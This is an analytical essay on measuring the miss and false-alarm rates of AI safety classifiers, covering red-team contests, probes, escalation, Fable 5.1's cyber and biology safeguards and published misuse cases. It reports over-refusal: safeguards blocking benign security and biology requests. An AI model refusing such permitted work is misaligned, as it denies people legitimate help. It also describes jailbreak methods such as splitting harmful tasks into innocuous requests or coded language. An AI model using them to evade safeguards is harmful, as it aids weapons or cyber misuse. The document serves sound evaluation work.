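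The paper's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent covers all queries, including any attacks the system caught, although Anthropic's summary describes it as the rate on harmless queries. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 0.05 per cent, but the miss rate could be almost anything. If 1 query in 10,000 were an attack, a million queries would include 100 attacks and produce about 500 refusals, which could include all of the attacks or none.

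### What 1,736 hours of attacks found

To look for misses, the team again paid people to attack the system, with rewards of up to $35,000, and gave them sample questions and the marking criteria. The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. No attack got answers to all eight test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

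This is the lowest rate of the four systems, but one hole is very little data. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 holes on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of one or none. The team had also replaced four of the eight questions since the earlier tests.

A paid contest can miss attacks that more determined people would find. In the contest on the two-stage system without a probe, nobody found a jailbreak that got the system to answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model. But expert attackers outside the contest found universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field. Cunningham and colleagues note that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

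Many of the attacks that beat the older design split a harmful question into pieces and hid them in harmless text, or had the model answer in coded language. Such disguises also make the model less useful. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 got 74.2 per cent right normally, but 32.3 per cent under one attack and 49 per cent under another. A missed attack may therefore yield a poor answer, though the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

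The team also tested probes on about 7,000 stored attack exchanges, all from people whose attempts had never entered the training data. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a general collection of chats, about 1.4 per cent of attacks succeeded against the best probe. The attackers were new, but they may well have used familiar methods, and every attack concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe also flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, and these extra false alarms would mostly not show up in tests on WildChat.

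Some misses during development came from bugs in the surrounding software. These bugs created effective jailbreaks that neither a better classifier nor an unknown label would have stopped.

### Escalation without a measure of novelty

Escalation partly serves the purpose of an unknown label, because it gives a doubtful exchange a second check instead of a refusal. But the probe scores only apparent harm, so an unfamiliar exchange gets the second check only if it looks harmful.

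A novelty detector could also send traffic to the second stage. If it flagged another 1 per cent of traffic, the second stage would have less than a fifth more to process, so the extra computation would not be a serious obstacle. The harder problem is that the second stage was trained on the same kind of synthetic data as the probe and may share its gaps. Their errors are still less alike than those of two separate classifiers, which suggests that internal signals carry some extra information, but the team measured this on attacks in familiar subjects.

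OpenAI's first stage for GPT-6 Astra picks out conversations by subject and passes them to the safety reasoner. OpenAI already used this kind of filter in 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with their own first stage, which looks for jailbreaks.

A subject filter should escalate a question about a new biological hazard even if it is plainly worded. A jailbreak filter is more likely to catch a question whose subject is disguised. The subject filter also escalates every harmless biology question, which is tolerable only if the slower check that follows is accurate.

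Anthropic now uses something close to a subject filter for cyber security. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a probe escalates any traffic it flags as related to cyber security, and a larger classifier then makes the decision together with the probe. To train the cyber classifiers, Anthropic collected exchanges that broke its rules, added likely jailbreaks and attacks from automated attackers, and gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts on its own.

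### Labels and test results for Fable 5.1

Fable 5.1 has separate classifiers for biology and cyber security. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that a flagged request in biology, chemistry or the life sciences normally goes to Claude Opus 5, and a flagged cyber request to the older Opus 4.8. The labels describe what a request seeks. For example, Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers more often work without the source. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes three possible outcomes for cyber prompts: allow, monitor or block. Monitoring is a middle option, but the choice still depends on the request's category, and no category exists for unfamiliar requests.

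Anthropic tested the cyber classifiers on harmful examples from all the categories it restricts and reports that they "fully saturate" the test, meaning they score at or near its maximum. This shows that the classifiers recognise the harms Anthropic has listed. The test did not use held-out attacks, and scores this high can no longer be used to tell a good classifier from a better one.

For a test on finding software flaws, Anthropic took examples from real traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged, then used a language model to grade them. This set can show how often the blocking classifiers and the probes give different results, but it leaves out any attack that the probes missed.

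Attackers who adapt to refusals are a harder test. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Another company, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5 in Anthropic's own test, where an automated attacker could make up to 400 calls per task, see when the safeguards blocked it, and go back to try another approach.

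These tests cover the whole system, including the model's own refusals, so they do not give a miss rate for the classifiers alone. They also have no matching false-alarm rate, and a system that blocked every cyber request would have done at least as well on them.

Anthropic adds that it has found no "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Fable 5. It rates severity by how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers could obtain it. A miss can be serious without being rated "critical". For example, ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) reports that the bypass found by Amazon's researchers led to Fable 5's temporary suspension, yet Anthropic says it has found no critical jailbreak for that model.

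### Complaints and measured rates

Security researchers complained soon after Fable 5's release in June 2026. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, as writing that the model "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another experienced security researcher, told TechCrunch that merely asking the model to write secure code triggered the safeguards.

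The complaints are credible, partly because Anthropic had said at launch that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and would sometimes block benign requests. But nobody knows how many similar requests were allowed, and people rarely post about a request that worked. The complaints also concern the launch version, which Anthropic has since changed.

Anthropic's measurements mostly compare one version with another. It sampled cyber-related traffic to Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, such as those patching known flaws. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5. This fits the complaints about the launch version. The language model's errors in picking sessions would affect the absolute block rates more than the ranking of the versions.

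Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. Anthropic reports that the August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in its testing. This is a relative figure, so it could mean a fall from 20 to 3 per cent of biology questions or from 2 to 0.3 per cent. It also includes fallbacks that Anthropic intends, so it does not measure false alarms directly.

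Anthropic's billing rules offer some evidence about false alarms. Anthropic charges for requests that a biology classifier blocks before the model has written anything, explaining that its false-alarm rates are lowest in biology and two other areas as of September 2026. It does not charge for cyber requests blocked at the same point, and it tells users to expect "high fallback rates" in that field.

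Anthropic's system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". If the rules restrict a subject, a vaccine researcher's blocked request about it does not count as an error, although it is still a false alarm for the researcher. The false-alarm rate in biology can therefore be low even though Anthropic still sends many virology, toxicology and drug-design requests to Opus 5 and does not recommend Fable for professional work in these areas.

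Independent measurements include such requests, but only on selected tasks. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40 per cent of the routine but difficult biology tasks in Wintermute and colleagues' benchmark. Complaints, company comparisons and benchmark rates all indicate that most false alarms affect people whose work is close to the boundary of what is allowed, but none gives the share of all legitimate biology or security work that the classifiers interrupt.

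### Projects made of ordinary requests

A classifier can also apply its rules to every request and still allow requests that help with a harmful project. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. Its testers sent over 6,500 requests and never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone.

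In ten sessions, testers split a task into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's rules allow. Six sessions produced no working attack. In the other four, the testers succeeded, but a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models to do about as well on their own, so splitting the task may have helped the testers little. Still, the safeguards let through the split requests that didn't state the aim, although they blocked requests that did.

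Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator in Iran who built phishing tools aimed at people in the country. The operator used free accounts in 16 separate organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the operator split the work into smaller tasks and sessions.

The report also presents five biology cases, which Anthropic believes are the first any company has published about possible use of its products for biological weapons. The report does not claim that the scientists involved meant harm.

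| Work | What the biology classifier did | What raised concern beyond the request |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application to alter a mosquito-borne virus | Blocked it | A military institute and a platform that hid users' locations |
| Plans for research on bird flu in mammals | Confined it to two of Anthropic's weakest models | A disguised location and thousands of messages over weeks |
| Grant application on how poxviruses evade immunity | Passed it | An account that resold access to more than a dozen customers |
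| Computer design of drugs from venom | Passed most of it | State support and toxins subject to export controls |
| Computer redesign of toxins | Passed most of it | Instructions to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports |

The poxvirus application explicitly aimed to weaken a virus, and Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour. Knowing which genes help a virus evade the immune system is useful both to someone who wants to remove them and to someone who wants to strengthen them. Anthropic says the classifier worked as designed in the venom and toxin cases. It is meant to stop novices from getting help with known weapons of catastrophic potential, whereas these researchers were working on new compounds.

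An unknown label seems most relevant to the new compounds, because the content itself was new. A novelty detector might have flagged them, along with other drug researchers' new molecules. A reviewer who saw only the request would have had little reason to stop it, since most of what concerned Anthropic was information about the user and the wider project.

Account-level review looks for such patterns across many conversations, together with details such as a user's institution or disguised location. In principle, many pieces of weak evidence can add up to strong evidence. As an invented example, suppose 1 account in 10,000 belongs to a weapons project, and each request on a certain subject is 1.2 times as likely to come from such an account as from ordinary research. One request would hardly change the odds that an account belongs to a weapons project, but fifty would multiply them by 1.2⁵⁰,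 or about 9,100, and bring them close to even.

That calculation treats the 50 requests as independent evidence, which they rarely are. A vaccine researcher may also ask 50 questions about one virus, so a different kind of evidence, such as an attempt to hide who is asking, may add more than another request on the same subject. Account-level review also has to deal with people who use several accounts and resellers who put many customers on one account. After Anthropic banned the accounts in the mosquito-borne virus case, the platform's operator returned within days.

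The platform also sent requests to more permissive models from other companies when Claude was likely to refuse them. Anthropic would count such a request as blocked or never see it, though the researcher may have got an answer from another model. Anthropic concludes that it can offer its strongest biology capabilities safely only to verified users, with account and institutional checks as well as classifiers.

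Even after an investigation, people can disagree about whether a case was an attack. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, told The New York Times that the findings were "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI. Tom's Guide stresses that Anthropic does not know whether the researchers wanted to make a deadly pathogen. A miss rate based on these cases would depend on which interpretation the developer used to label them.

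### Looking for misses in traffic that passed

Anthropic chose its published cases because they were notable and new, and says they are not typical of misuse. The cases come from accounts it found, so they cannot show how many similar accounts it missed. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential.

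None of the published misuse involved Fable or the related Mythos models, except for one case of copying a model's abilities. Their stronger safeguards may have worked, as they seem to have done in the bird flu case. But the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Anthropic didn't release Fable 5 until 9 June. Misuse of the newer models could also have gone unnoticed.

Anthropic has opened a programme for outsiders to report cyber jailbreaks. Such reports show that particular attacks work, but not how often attackers use them.

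A developer could instead review a random sample of requests that passed. With the earlier invented figures of 1 attack in 10,000 requests and a 40 per cent miss rate, a sample of 10,000 would contain 0.4 missed attacks on average, so finding 20 would take about 500,000 reviews. If the company has agreed not to keep customers' data, as on the platform in the mosquito-borne virus case, there may be no stored requests to review.

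A novelty detector could make that search more efficient without blocking anyone. If it flagged 1 per cent of legitimate requests and half of the missed attacks, reviewers could find the same 20 attacks in about 10,000 reviews. The developer would still need a smaller random sample of the unflagged requests to estimate how many attacks the detector missed. Reviewers would also need to be able to recognise an attack from what they saw.
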